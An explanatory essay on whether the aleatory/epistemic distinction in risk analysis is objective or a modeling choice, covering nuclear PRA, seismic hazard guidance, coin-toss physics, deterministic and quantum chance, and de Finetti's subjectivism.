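# Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Risk Analysis: An Objective Distinction or a Modeling Choice?

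## What risk analysts mean by aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Risk analysts estimate how likely various harms are and how bad they would be, so that someone can decide what to build, regulate or avoid. They usually sort their uncertainties into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is what an analyst represents as chance, or as variability from one case to the next. Epistemic uncertainty is what an analyst represents as ignorance of something fixed, such as a failure rate or the right model of a fire. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a textbook page for engineers, traces "aleatory" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice; "epistemic" comes from the Greek for knowledge.

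*Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, classifies the number of times a safety relief valve operates before it fails as aleatory, and the true value of the valve's failure rate as epistemic. An engineer could know the rate precisely and still not know whether the valve will stick tomorrow. The old dispute over whether this distinction exists in the world or only in analysts' models is partly about what the terms mean.

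### Scenarios, frequencies and consequences

The two terms are used mainly in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that engineers apply to nuclear plants and other hazardous systems. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced such an assessment to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list in which each line gives a scenario, its likelihood and a measure of the damage. An analyst can sort the lines by damage and add up the likelihoods, starting with the worst scenario, to produce a risk curve, which shows the probability of damage at or above any given level.

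Kaplan and Garrick wanted the whole curve and objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent mishap. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* still lists the product as an often-used definition. Kaplan and Garrick also added a final entry to the list of scenarios, to cover every scenario that nobody has thought of yet. The analyst estimates its likelihood from the fact that no such scenario has happened so far.

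In a nuclear PRA, the scenarios are accident sequences. Each starts with a disturbance and specifies which safety systems then work or fail. The core damage frequency, measured in events per reactor-year, is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damage to the reactor core.

### Probability of frequency

Analysts who present a risk curve are soon asked how confident they are in it. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability to make sense of this question, which seems empty at first because the curve's likelihoods already measure confidence. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, and they held that it is a definite number even when the trials are only imagined. A probability is a degree of belief, and they defined its scale with a lottery basket holding a thousand well-mixed, numbered coupons. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.632 is as confident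 as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower while blindfolded.

The analyst can then use both. Each scenario has a frequency, meaning how often it would occur if people took the same course of action a great many times, and the analyst spreads a probability distribution over the values that this frequency might have. This is the convention of "probability of frequency". With a coin, the question of whether the next toss will land heads calls for one number. The question of what share φ of 10,000 tosses will land heads calls for a curve *p*(φ) over the possible shares. The number follows from the curve, because it is the curve's mean:

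P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ *p*(φ) dφ

The curve does not follow from the number, so the two-layer answer carries more information.

Nuclear analysts use the convention routinely, and equipment records show what the second layer adds. In industry-wide data from 2015 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces, explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452. The raw fractions are close, about 0.4% and 0.3%, but they don't show how much less certain the valves' true failure probability is. With only three failures, it remains quite uncertain, while the generators' 75,452 trials are enough to estimate theirs within a narrow range.

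### A plant with an unknown accident rate

The probabilities in a real PRA are very small, so a toy example with larger ones is easier to follow. Suppose a plant's yearly accident probability is either 0.02 or 0.18, and the analyst does not know which but thinks the two equally likely. The true value stays the same from year to year, and given that value, the years are independent. The mean probability is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10. A second plant has a yearly accident probability that the analyst knows to be 0.10.

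For next year alone, the two-rate plant and the known plant have the same probability of an accident, so a bettor should offer the same odds on both. Over a longer period, the probabilities differ. The known plant has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of going ten years without an accident. For the two-rate plant, the probability is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 if its rate is the low one and 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14 if it is the high one, which averages to about 0.48. Because the same unknown rate applies in all ten years, long runs without an accident are more likely than the mean rate alone would suggest. Repeated accidents are also more likely. The two-rate plant has a 0.0164 chance of accidents in both of the next two years, compared with 0.01 for the known plant.

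Real systems are too complicated for this kind of arithmetic, and analysts simulate them instead. Monte Carlo simulation means running a model many times on randomly drawn inputs and counting the results. The two-loop version keeps ignorance and chance apart by drawing them at different stages. For the two-rate plant it goes like this:

1. In the outer loop, draw the yearly accident probability, 0.02 or 0.18, at even odds.
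2. In the inner loop, hold that value fixed, simulate many ten-year histories, and record the share of them without an accident.
3. Go back to step 1 and repeat.

The recorded shares cluster near 0.82 and near 0.14, with about half the outer draws in each cluster. The distance between the clusters reflects ignorance of the rate, because each share already includes the effect of chance.

Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, applied the same scheme to a cracking pipe weld in a reactor. For every outer draw, their program ran a complete inner sample through a physical model to calculate when a crack starts, how deep it has grown, and at what pressure the weld would burst at an age of 60 years. An outer draw can also set the parameters of an inner distribution. If the metal's strength follows a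 bell curve, the outer loop can draw that curve's mean and variance, and the inner loop then draws individual strengths from it.

Suppose an analyst moves the draw of the two-rate plant's accident probability into the inner loop. If the program draws the value once for each ten-year history, nothing remains to vary in the outer loop, and the output shrinks to a single figure, 0.48. This relabels ignorance as chance and changes how the result is displayed, but it leaves every forecast about the plant the same. If the program instead draws a new value for every simulated year, the figure drops to 0.35, exactly as for the known plant. The analyst is then making a different claim about the plant, that nothing about its accident rate carries over from one year to the next, and accident records could provide evidence against that claim.

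### Three criteria under one pair of names

Analysts can agree on all of this and still disagree about which uncertainties are aleatory, partly because of the standard definitions. Some of the most careful definitions come from earthquake engineering. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Their mean results differed significantly for most sites, and nobody fully explained why. The institute, the US Department of Energy and the reactor regulator then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to write better guidance, which was published as *Recommendations for PSHA* (1997). PSHA, or probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, is the estimation of how often the shaking at a site will exceed each of a range of levels.

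In its opening chapter, the committee defined epistemic uncertainties as those that arise from imperfect current scientific understanding and that more research and better data could in principle reduce. It described aleatory uncertainties as "random" in character and wrote that they "for all practical purposes cannot be known in detail or cannot be reduced". In the next chapter, it instead defined aleatory uncertainties as those that belong to the "model of the world", the mathematical description of the physical situation, and epistemic uncertainties as those about whether that model is valid and what values its parameters have.

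These passages contain three criteria:

- **Source.** An uncertainty is aleatory if it comes from variability in the thing under study, and epistemic if it comes from a gap in the analyst's knowledge.
- **Reducibility.** It is aleatory if further study cannot shrink it, and epistemic if further study can.
- **Place in the model.** It is aleatory if it sits among the random variables of the model of the world, and epistemic if it sits in the distribution laid over that model's parameters and rivals.

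SSHAC illustrated the last of these with a case much like the two-rate plant. An event occurs at a rate of either 0.01 a year, with probability 0.4, or 0.001 a year, with probability 0.6. The formula for the chance of no event in *t* years, e^(−0.01*t*) or e^(−0.001*t*), is part of the model of the world, while the weights 0.4 and 0.6 are part of the epistemic model on top of it.

The criteria often agree. For example, uncertainty about which rate the two-rate plant has comes from a lack of knowledge, a long enough record would remove it, and it belongs in the outer loop. The committee offered a similar thought experiment. With thousands of years of earthquake records for a site, epistemic uncertainty would fall almost to zero, but the strongest shaking of the coming year would still be unpredictable.

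The same thought experiment also shows that an uncertainty can be epistemic in one sense and aleatory in another. Regulators can't wait thousands of years to license a reactor, so for them much of the uncertainty that is epistemic by source and by place is practically irreducible. The reverse also happens. Crack growth in a weld depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that a model may treat these conditions as a statistical distribution, which suits a question about a weld picked at random, or as knowable facts, which suits a question about one particular weld. In the first model the copper content is aleatory by place, although an inspector could measure it.

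SSHAC largely conceded the problem. The committee called the division "somewhat arbitrary" and granted that more elaborate models might partly reduce the uncertainty it labeled aleatory, but wrote that it would give up that hope for its own purposes. It claimed that aleatory uncertainty can never be removed, but added that this holds only until someone changes the model. Unwin and colleagues likewise regard irreducibility, at least outside quantum physics, as more a matter of practicality than of principle. A mechanical engineering standard that SimTK quotes, by contrast, equates "irreducible" with "aleatory" and "reducible" with "epistemic". Its example of irreducible uncertainty is the yield strength of the steel in a production lot of beams, which a laboratory could presumably measure for each beam.

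The labels matter because they determine what an analyst asks. For a study of the Peach Bottom reactor in the 1980s, a group of experts gave probabilities for five pressures at which the containment building might fail. According to SSHAC, the reviewers each had a somewhat different idea of what those probabilities meant. An analyst who assumes there is one true failure pressure asks how likely each candidate is to be the true one, while an analyst who assumes the failure pressure varies from occasion to occasion asks what fraction of failures occurs at each pressure and how unsure the expert is of that fraction. The group eventually judged the variation to be generally small and dropped it.

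Place in the model is the only one of the three criteria that an outsider can check by reading the model. Judging whether an uncertainty is reducible requires a view on what data anyone could collect, and judging its source requires a view on whether randomness exists in the world at all.

### What a probability is, and what "objective" means

That last matter depends on what a probability is, and philosophers have several answers. On the frequency reading, it is the share of similar events that turn out a certain way, so a plant's accident probability is the share of similar plant-years in which an accident occurs. On the propensity reading, which ELTE's *Interpretations of probability*, a set of university lecture slides, credits to Karl Popper in 1957, it is a tendency that a physical set-up has even on a single occasion. On the degree-of-belief reading, which the same slides credit to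 Bruno de Finetti in 1937, it is how strongly a person with given evidence expects something. Frequencies and propensities are candidates for objective chance, a probability that is a feature of the world whatever anyone believes.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that the frequency school and the belief school were both right but were talking about different things. Their account clarifies the terms more than it resolves the philosophical dispute. By the frequency of turbine trips at a plant, they meant the average in a thought experiment in which the plant runs for many millions of years. Nobody will run that experiment, and someone has to specify what stays the same throughout it, such as the crew, the maintenance schedule and the age of the pipes. An analyst can also use the two-layer format while holding that both layers represent belief. SSHAC saw no inconsistency in this and cited a theorem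 of de Finetti's in support.

The word "objective" needs the same care, because writers on risk use it in at least three senses.

A probability is objective in the *mind-independent* sense if it would have the same value even if nobody had ever thought about it. If the two-rate plant has a propensity of 0.18 to fail each year, that probability is objective in this sense.

It is objective in the *evidence-fixed* sense if the evidence and the question together leave only one right answer. Kaplan and Garrick took this idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a probability describes a state of knowledge, but that two reasoners with the same total background must assign the same one. They extended it to the whole family of risk curves. The two-rate plant's 0.10 for next year could be objective in this sense even though it is not mind-independent, since the plant's own rate is either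 0.02 or 0.18. This is a strong claim, because it requires the evidence to determine even odds between the two rates, and many who interpret probability as belief, including de Finetti, deny that evidence determines so much.

Something is objective in the *model-invariant* sense if it is the same in every acceptable model. This is the sense at issue in the National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty* (1997), a chapter from the panel of seismologists and engineers that reviewed the SSHAC guidance. (The council is part of the US National Academies, not the reactor regulator with the same initials.) The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic, because the amount of uncertainty in each category differs between equally legitimate models of the same earthquakes. However, it expected the mean hazard, which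 is the probability of the harmful event averaged over all epistemic uncertainty, to be about the same whichever model the analyst used.

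## Whether coin tosses and other deterministic processes have objective chances

A tossed coin, the standard textbook example of chance, obeys Newton's laws. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that when the machine launched a coin in exactly the same way, it landed the same way. If the launch determines which side lands up, it is unclear what the probability of one half describes. It may only measure the ignorance of people who can't see the launch precisely, as it would for a coin that has already landed out of sight.

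The same puzzle arises in physics. In *Determinism and chance from a Humean perspective*, Frigg and Hoefer (2010) point out that classical statistical mechanics assigns a probability to a gas spreading from one half of a container to the other, while assuming that the gas is deterministic. Valves, welds and earthquake faults presumably follow deterministic laws too. If determinism rules out objective chance, hardly any uncertainty in engineering is aleatory by source.

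### The argument that determinism rules out chance

A process is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. The best-known argument against chance in such a process begins with a rule about how chance should guide belief. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis (1980) imagined someone who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 50% and then learns that the coin is lopsided and has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. Lewis held that if she somehow stays certain about the chance, she should still be 50% confident of heads, because the earlier tosses are evidence about the next one only insofar as they are evidence about its chance.

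Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle. In the notation of *Lewis on chance*, a set of lecture notes, *A* is any event, *X* is the proposition that the chance of *A* at time *t* is *x*, and *C* is any reasonable initial set of degrees of belief. Then

*C*(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*

for any evidence *E* that is admissible at *t*. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on *A* only through the chance of *A*. A reliable report from the future that the coin landed heads would be inadmissible. Lewis did count history and the theory of chance as admissible, as Jenann Ismael notes in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, and this assumption causes the trouble for a deterministic coin:

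1. Suppose that just after the launch the chance of heads is one half.
2. The exact launch belongs to history, so it is admissible, and so are the laws. By the Principal Principle, someone who knew both should believe in heads to degree one half.
3. But the launch and the laws together entail one face, say heads. Someone who knew both should be certain of heads.
4. Nobody can reasonably do both, so the chance was not one half. It was 1, or it would have been 0 if the launch led to tails.

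Lewis accepted this conclusion. Schaffer (2007) also accepts it in *Deterministic Chance?*, arguing that chance is conceptually tied to possibility, time, intrinsicness, lawhood and causation as well as belief, and that in a deterministic world only chances of 0 and 1 are consistent with these ties. The tie to possibility provides a second argument for the conclusion. An event with a positive chance should be able to happen, given the past and the laws, but once the launch has determined that the coin will land heads, it cannot land tails.

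### How launch speed and spin determine the face

The argument is harder to accept because coins land heads about half the time whatever anyone knows or believes, and physics can explain why.

The mathematician Joseph Keller worked out the simplest case in 1986. His coin has no thickness, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. George (2019), in *How does a coin toss?*, derives Keller's condition for heads in a few lines. A coin that starts heads up and leaves the hand at upward speed *u* returns to its starting height after a time of 2*u*/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If it spins at ω radians per second, it has by then turned through an angle of 2*u*ω/*g*. It shows heads if this angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns, so for some whole number *n*

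(2*n* − ½) π*g*/2*u* < ω < (2*n* + ½) π*g*/2*u*

On a graph of spin against speed, the launches that give heads and tails form alternating curved bands. At a given speed *u*, each band covers a range of spins π*g*/2*u* wide, so the bands get thinner as the toss gets faster. George found that he tossed coins at about 4 meters per second, which gives a flight of about 0.82 seconds and bands about 0.6 revolutions per second wide. At that speed, a coin spinning 19.5 times a second makes 15.9 turns and lands heads. At 20 times a second it makes 16.3 turns and lands tails, but launching it at 3.9 meters per second with the same spin gives heads again.

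People can't usually control their thumbs that well, so their launches spread over many bands. Neighboring bands of heads and tails are almost equally wide. If the probability density of launches varies smoothly, it hardly changes from one band to the next, so each heads band is about as probable as the tails band beside it. The total probability of heads is therefore about one half, almost regardless of where the distribution peaks or what shape it has.

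This reasoning is called the method of arbitrary functions, because the function that describes the launches can be nearly anything. *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin* (Yong and Mahadevan, 2010) traces the method to Henri Poincaré, who applied it to roulette, and to Eberhard Hopf, who showed how physical processes produce stable frequencies. Mahadevan and Yong explain in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* that the probability of one half for Keller's coin is exact only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

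Ordinary tosses come close to a one-half probability of heads fairly easily. Suppose the number of turns follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a turn, or about 3% for a coin that turns 16 times. The probability of heads is then between 0.495 and 0.505 wherever the curve is centered. With a standard deviation of a quarter turn, it can be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.68. A "smooth" distribution must therefore be wide compared with the bands.

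A coin's probability of landing heads depends on the physics of the toss as well as the coin's symmetry, as thick coins show. John von Neumann is said to have answered that a coin would land on its edge a third of the time if its thickness were about 0.354 of its diameter, presumably by treating every orientation as equally likely. But a tossed coin conserves angular momentum, so it can't reach every orientation. For a coin that spins end over end, Yong and Mahadevan calculated a ratio of 1/√3, or about 0.577, and their tossing experiments supported the theory. Their calculation gets the physics right while assuming the same ignorance of the coin's orientation as von Neumann's.

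### The bias toward the starting side

Real coins also wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery added this to Keller's model in *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007), which Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains step by step. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the face that starts on top. During the flight the arrow circles around a fixed direction, the axis of the coin's angular momentum, and keeps a constant angle ψ to it. The starting side is up whenever

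cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ > 0

where θ is the arrow's position on its circle. The second term swings evenly between positive and negative, but the first is never negative, so the coin usually spends more of its flight with the starting side up. If θ at the moment of the catch is uniformly distributed, the probability of landing on the starting side, for ψ between 45° and 135°, is

*p*(ψ) = ½ + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

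This probability equals one half only at ψ = 90°, Keller's end-over-end flip. It is 0.510 at 80° and about 0.608 at 60°. *Dynamics and Probability in the Toss of a Coin* (Li, 2023) reports that Diaconis and his colleagues estimated the probability at 50.83% from the angles they measured in real flips.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. Forty-eight people filmed themselves flipping coins of 44 currencies and denominations by hand, in sequences of about 100. They chose the first starting side at random or by an algorithm, then began each later flip from whichever side had landed up. They repeated any flip they failed to catch. Of 350,757 flips, 178,079 landed on the starting side, or 50.8%, with a 95% credible interval of 50.6% to 50.9%. Heads came up in 50.0% of flips, so the coins favored neither heads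 nor tails.

The flippers knew the hypothesis, and Bartoš and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule out manipulation, though they think it unlikely. The share of flips that landed on the starting side also varied widely between people, with 48.7% for one participant and 60.1% for another. Leaving out the four people above 53% lowered the overall figure to 50.6%. The bias also shrank with practice, perhaps because people learned to flip with less wobble, although fatigue could have played a part.

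These data would look the same whether one called the probability of a single toss chance or ignorance, but they can show whether one person's flips share a tendency that another person's flips lack. Bartoš and colleagues compared statistical models with and without such personal differences, and the data favored the models with them by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁴. Part of the apparent difference between people came from practice, since some flipped far more coins than others.

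### Replies from the defenders of deterministic chance

Several philosophers accept that the way a coin is launched determines which face lands up, but still hold that the coin has an objective probability of about one half. They disagree about where the argument that determinism rules out such probabilities goes wrong.

In *Deterministic Chance*, Glynn (2010) rejects the premise that an event has only one chance at a given time. He observes that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws, and would have them even in a deterministic world. For instance, Mendel's laws give a probability of one half that a parent passes on a given one of its two copies of a gene, whether or not the motions of molecules already determine which copy it will be. Glynn holds that chances are relative to a level of description. The chance that a coin lands heads can be one half at the level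 of tosses and 1 at the level of exact trajectories, without contradiction.

Barry Loewer objects to the premise that the laws include only rules for how one state leads to the next. He builds on Lewis's own theory. According to the blog post *From Chance to Credence*, that theory defines the chance of an event as the value that the best theory assigns to it. The best theory is the one with the best combination of simplicity and informativeness. Loewer argues that it will include a probability distribution over the initial state of the universe, since this adds a lot of information while making the theory only slightly more complex. To obtain chances between 0 and 1, he must also treat exact microscopic facts about the past as inadmissible.

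Carl Hoefer also denies that everything about the past is admissible. He assigns chances to types of set-up, such as a person flipping a coin, based on stable patterns in actual events. Both he and Loewer rely on a broadly Humean view, on which laws and chances summarize events rather than produce them. Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, defends deterministic chance without that view. She argues that the link between chance and possibility doesn't require us to deny deterministic chance, and that denying it brings metaphysical commitments that our best science does not need.

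Michael Strevens argues that the one-half probability of heads need not measure ignorance, even if the fundamental laws contain no probabilities. On his account, the probability rests on two physical facts, neither of them about anyone's beliefs. Across the range of possible launches, those that produce heads and those that produce tails alternate in narrow, even bands, and the launches people actually make over long runs are smoothly distributed.

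Wayne Myrvold's account starts from people's beliefs about how a coin is launched. He argues that these beliefs may differ greatly, but if they are reasonable, the physics of the toss will lead people to nearly the same probability of heads. He calls the resulting probabilities epistemic chances, and so denies that a probability must be either a purely physical chance or just a report of someone's opinion. Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, also accepts a third kind of probability but describes it differently. He thinks that the probabilities of statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory are objective without being chances, and that their main role in an explanation is to convey how things would have gone in other circumstances.

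These replies rebut the charge that one half is only an opinion. Somebody who expected an ordinary vigorous toss to land heads 70% of the time would be wrong, whatever anyone believed. The replies do less to answer Lewis's worry about guidance, since someone who knew the exact launch should ignore the one half, as defenders of deterministic chances can accept. The deterministic coin has a chance between 0 and 1 if a chance is a stable feature of a type of process, but not if a chance is by definition a number that no information about the past could improve on.

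### The source of the distribution over launches

The laws of motion determine which face each launch produces, but they do not supply a probability distribution over launches. They allow a world in which every launch anyone ever makes happens to produce heads. Dismissing that world as wildly improbable presupposes a probability for launches. The method of arbitrary functions weakens this assumption but does not remove it, because it still requires the distribution over launches to be smooth.

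The assumption sometimes fails. Diaconis's machine launched the coin in nearly the same way every time. According to Techdirt's *That Random Coin Toss?*, when 13 people tried to get as many heads as possible in 300 flips each, all of them got more heads than tails, and one reached 68%. George describes the change from certainty to chance as a gradual loss of control. He considers a tosser who aims for the middle of a heads band and makes errors of equal size in speed and spin. Heads is certain as long as the errors stay inside the band. When the range of error is three times as large, his formula gives a 5/9 probability of heads, and at five times it gives 13/25.

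Each of the defenders' answers is open to an objection. Strevens can point to the launches people have made, but forecasting next year's tosses also requires assuming that people will keep launching coins in much the same way. Loewer makes the distribution a law, which helps only those who accept his account of laws. Myrvold takes it from reasonable belief, so critics can reply that the coin's probability was partly subjective from the beginning.

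A vigorous toss evens out differences in speed and spin, but not in the wobble angle ψ, which stays constant throughout the flight. The figure of 50.8% therefore depends on how these 48 people flipped, and a different group could have produced another number. Failure rates in a risk assessment are probably more like the 50.8% than the one half. How often a valve sticks depends on its wear, dirt and maintenance, and nothing resembling Keller's bands makes these details cancel out. Such a rate can still be a fact about a population of valves, but someone has to specify the population and the conditions.

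### Quantum events

Radioactive decay is a better candidate for chance that no information could remove. In standard quantum mechanics, the complete state of an atom and the laws give only a probability that it will decay in the next hour, so the argument from determinism does not apply. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, contrast quantum randomness with the roll of a die, which is random only relative to a model that leaves out the microscopic details. They write that for quantum randomness no richer class of models would restore determinism.

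That is true within the standard theory, but physicists disagree about what the theory describes. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and move deterministically. The probabilities come from a distribution over their initial positions, so we again have to explain where the distribution comes from. The Everett interpretation is also deterministic, and in it every possible outcome of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. In collapse theories such as GRW, named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, chance is instead part of the basic laws. Bohmian mechanics makes the same practical predictions as the standard theory, so ordinary experiments can't decide between them. Quantum events are the strongest case for objective chance, but not a conclusive one.

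Even if quantum chance is real, it may have little to do with most accidents. For a 5-gram coin whose position is definite to within a nanometer, the uncertainty principle requires a spread in speed of only about 10⁻²³ meters per second, while changing which face lands up takes a difference of about 0.1 meters per second. Quantum events would have to affect the toss indirectly, for example through molecular events in the tosser's nerves.

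Some systems amplify tiny disturbances. A particle from a radioactive decay can flip a bit in a computer's memory or damage a strand of DNA. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small differences grow until they affect large events. If quantum mechanics is indeterministic, an accident several years away may today have an objective chance strictly between 0 and 1.

But that chance need not equal the number in the risk assessment. The industry failure rate for emergency diesel generators, about 0.3% of trials, is an average over many machines and occasions. If one generator has a cracked fuel line, its quantum chance of failing today may be close to 1, while the chance for a sound generator may be almost 0. The 0.3% could be an accurate frequency for the whole group without being the quantum chance for any generator in it.

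## The argument that every probability in a risk assessment is a degree of belief

The industry failure rate for diesel generators is a count of failures divided by a count of trials, so it is about as factual as any number in a risk assessment. But an assessment uses it as the probability that a particular generator will fail when its plant loses power. Subjectivists hold that this probability is a degree of belief, and so is every other probability in the assessment, whether the analyst labels it aleatory or epistemic.

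Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, opened his *Theory of Probability* (1974) by declaring in capitals that probability does not exist. Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* that de Finetti was rejecting only the idea that nature contains probabilities in the way it contains masses and temperatures. He thought they do exist as coherent degrees of belief, meaning ones that obey the rules of probability. The British statistician Dennis Lindley also held that all uncertainty is epistemic, and Winkler (1996) made the same point in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*: "At a very basic level, uncertainty is uncertainty." George Apostolakis of MIT defended the subjectivist view of safety assessments in papers of 1978 and 1990.

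### The premises

Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A risk assessment concerns particular future events, such as an accident at this plant in the next ten years.
2. The probabilities it assigns to those events rest on the analyst's evidence.
3. The analyst may use a chance model, for example one in which accidents occur independently at a constant yearly rate, but choosing that model is also a judgment.
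4. So all of these probabilities express how strongly someone with that evidence expects something, and the uncertainty is all of one kind.

Institutions that rely on the distinction have conceded much of this. The National Research Council panel quotes SSHAC as reporting that leading philosophers, including de Finetti, believe that "there is only one kind of uncertainty", namely lack of knowledge. SSHAC added that its two terms did not imply a fundamental difference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training lecture lists both of Apostolakis's papers and summarizes the subjective view as "all uncertainties are epistemic". An aleatory model is still useful on that view because it incorporates the analyst's understanding of the underlying process and gives people parameters to discuss.

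The first premise fits earthquakes well. The council's panel observed that users of a hazard study usually care about rare events in the near future, which depend largely on the present condition of the crust near the site. A frequency taken over many thousands of years includes times when the crust was in a different condition. The premise looks weaker for a regulator who wants to know what share of a fleet's generators will fail to start next year. That share is still a particular future quantity, and the regulator can have degrees of belief about it. But it is also a frequency and a fact about machines, so the first premise does not remove frequencies from risk analysis.

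Nuclear history illustrates the second premise. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) reports that safety experts had thought severe core damage extremely unlikely until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one event in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. Only the experts' information about the reactors had changed. Apostolakis adds that highly reliable systems fail too rarely for analysts to estimate probabilities by dividing failures by trials, so analysts combine past experience with expert judgment.

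However, the conclusion doesn't follow from the second premise. Astronomers' estimates of the distance to the Moon also rest on evidence, but the distance itself is not a degree of belief. The argument also needs the assumption that there is no true probability for the analyst to estimate.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter defends this assumption in a December 2024 essay, reprinted in Scientific American as *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. He points out that we can check a forecast temperature against a thermometer but have nothing to check a 70% chance of rain against, because it either rains or it doesn't. He concludes that numerical probabilities are constructions based on judgments and often doubtful assumptions, and that it makes no sense to treat them as estimates of true values in fields such as risk analysis and catastrophe modeling. He sets aside the quantum world and allows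 a few other exceptions, including dice, roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and genetic inheritance. Few inputs to a reactor study resemble these exceptions, which are similar to the vigorous coin toss.

A degree of belief can still fit the record poorly. Critics of risk assessment at NASA often cited old studies that put the chance of losing a space shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 flights. By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had been that small and independent on each flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. An early quantitative assessment gave a 90% confidence range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76. At 1 in 76, that probability would have been about 0.44.

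Spiegelhalter illustrates the third premise by asking an audience for the probability that a coin will land heads, sometimes using a coin with two heads. Their answer of 50% relies on trusting him. He makes the same point about a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. The reported P value of 0.0001 depends on assuming that patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same underlying probability of survival. Neither assumption was true, though the effect was strong enough that this hardly mattered.

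This premise seems right, but a judgment can still be open to evidence. For instance, an analyst who had judged all coin flippers alike should have dropped that judgment after seeing the data from the 48 flippers.

### De Finetti's theorem

Analysts get useful results by estimating unknown rates from observed frequencies, which is odd if there are no objective chances. De Finetti explained this with a theorem that grew out of his work in 1931. The theorem starts from exchangeability, the judgment that the order of a series of events makes no difference to its probability. Someone who judges a plant's years exchangeable gives "accident, clean, clean" the same probability as "clean, clean, accident". Exchangeability is weaker than independence. The essay *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* explains the difference with draws from an urn. If the draws were independent, you would learn nothing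 about the next marble from a hundred red ones in a row, but exchangeable beliefs allow you to learn from them.

Suppose a person's beliefs about accident years are exchangeable for series of any length. The theorem states that there is then exactly one distribution μ, over numbers θ between 0 and 1, such that any particular series of *n* years with *k* accidents has the probability

P(series) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ μ(dθ)

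The term θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ would be the probability of the series if the years were independent and each had an accident chance of θ. The distribution μ looks just like uncertainty about that chance. So the person's beliefs have the two-level form of "probability of frequency", even if they have never thought about a chance or a frequency.

Schwarz (2025) sketches a proof in *De Finetti's Gambit* that treats the *n* years as the start of a much longer series of *N* years, of which a share *r* have accidents. Because every order is equally probable, the first *n* years are like *n* balls drawn without replacement from an urn of *N* balls, of which *rN* are marked. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the draws hardly change the share of marked balls, so they are almost independent and each has a probability of about *r* of producing a marked ball. Averaging over the person's beliefs about *r* then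 approximates the integral, and the approximation becomes exact as *N* grows without limit.

Suppose one analyst states the odds at which she would bet on each possible three-year sequence of years with and without an accident at a plant, and never mentions accident rates. A second analyst is sure that the probability of an accident is 0.10 each year, independently of other years.

| Accidents in three years | Possible orders | Probability of each order, first analyst | Probability of each order, second analyst |
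|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.74628 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.07012 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01348 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.00292 | 0.001 |

Both analysts have exchangeable beliefs, and both give an accident next year a probability of 0.10. The first analyst's probabilities match those for the two-rate plant, whose yearly accident probability is either 0.02 or 0.18 with even odds. For example, "accident, clean, clean" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.82² = 0.07012. Three years of odds do not determine μ, but if she continued the same pattern for ever longer series, we could recover both rates and the even odds between them from her bets alone.

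Her beliefs also determine how she updates her probability as accident records come in. After an accident in the first year, her probability for the second year is 0.0164/0.10, or 0.164. If the second year has no accident, her probability for the third is about 0.161, and it would be the same if the two years had come in the opposite order. After two years with no accident, it is about 0.086. The second analyst's probability stays at 0.10 whatever happens.

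Others describe the difference between the two analysts with the words "epistemic" and "aleatory", but we can state it entirely in terms of belief. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* contrasts a coin toss with a chess game between two people chosen at random. Someone might assign a probability of one half to both heads and a win by the first player, but expect only the probability of heads to stay the same as more information comes in. A subjectivist can accept that contrast as a difference in how beliefs respond to evidence. So even if all uncertainty is of one kind, an analyst who treats the first plant like the second has changed her forecasts.

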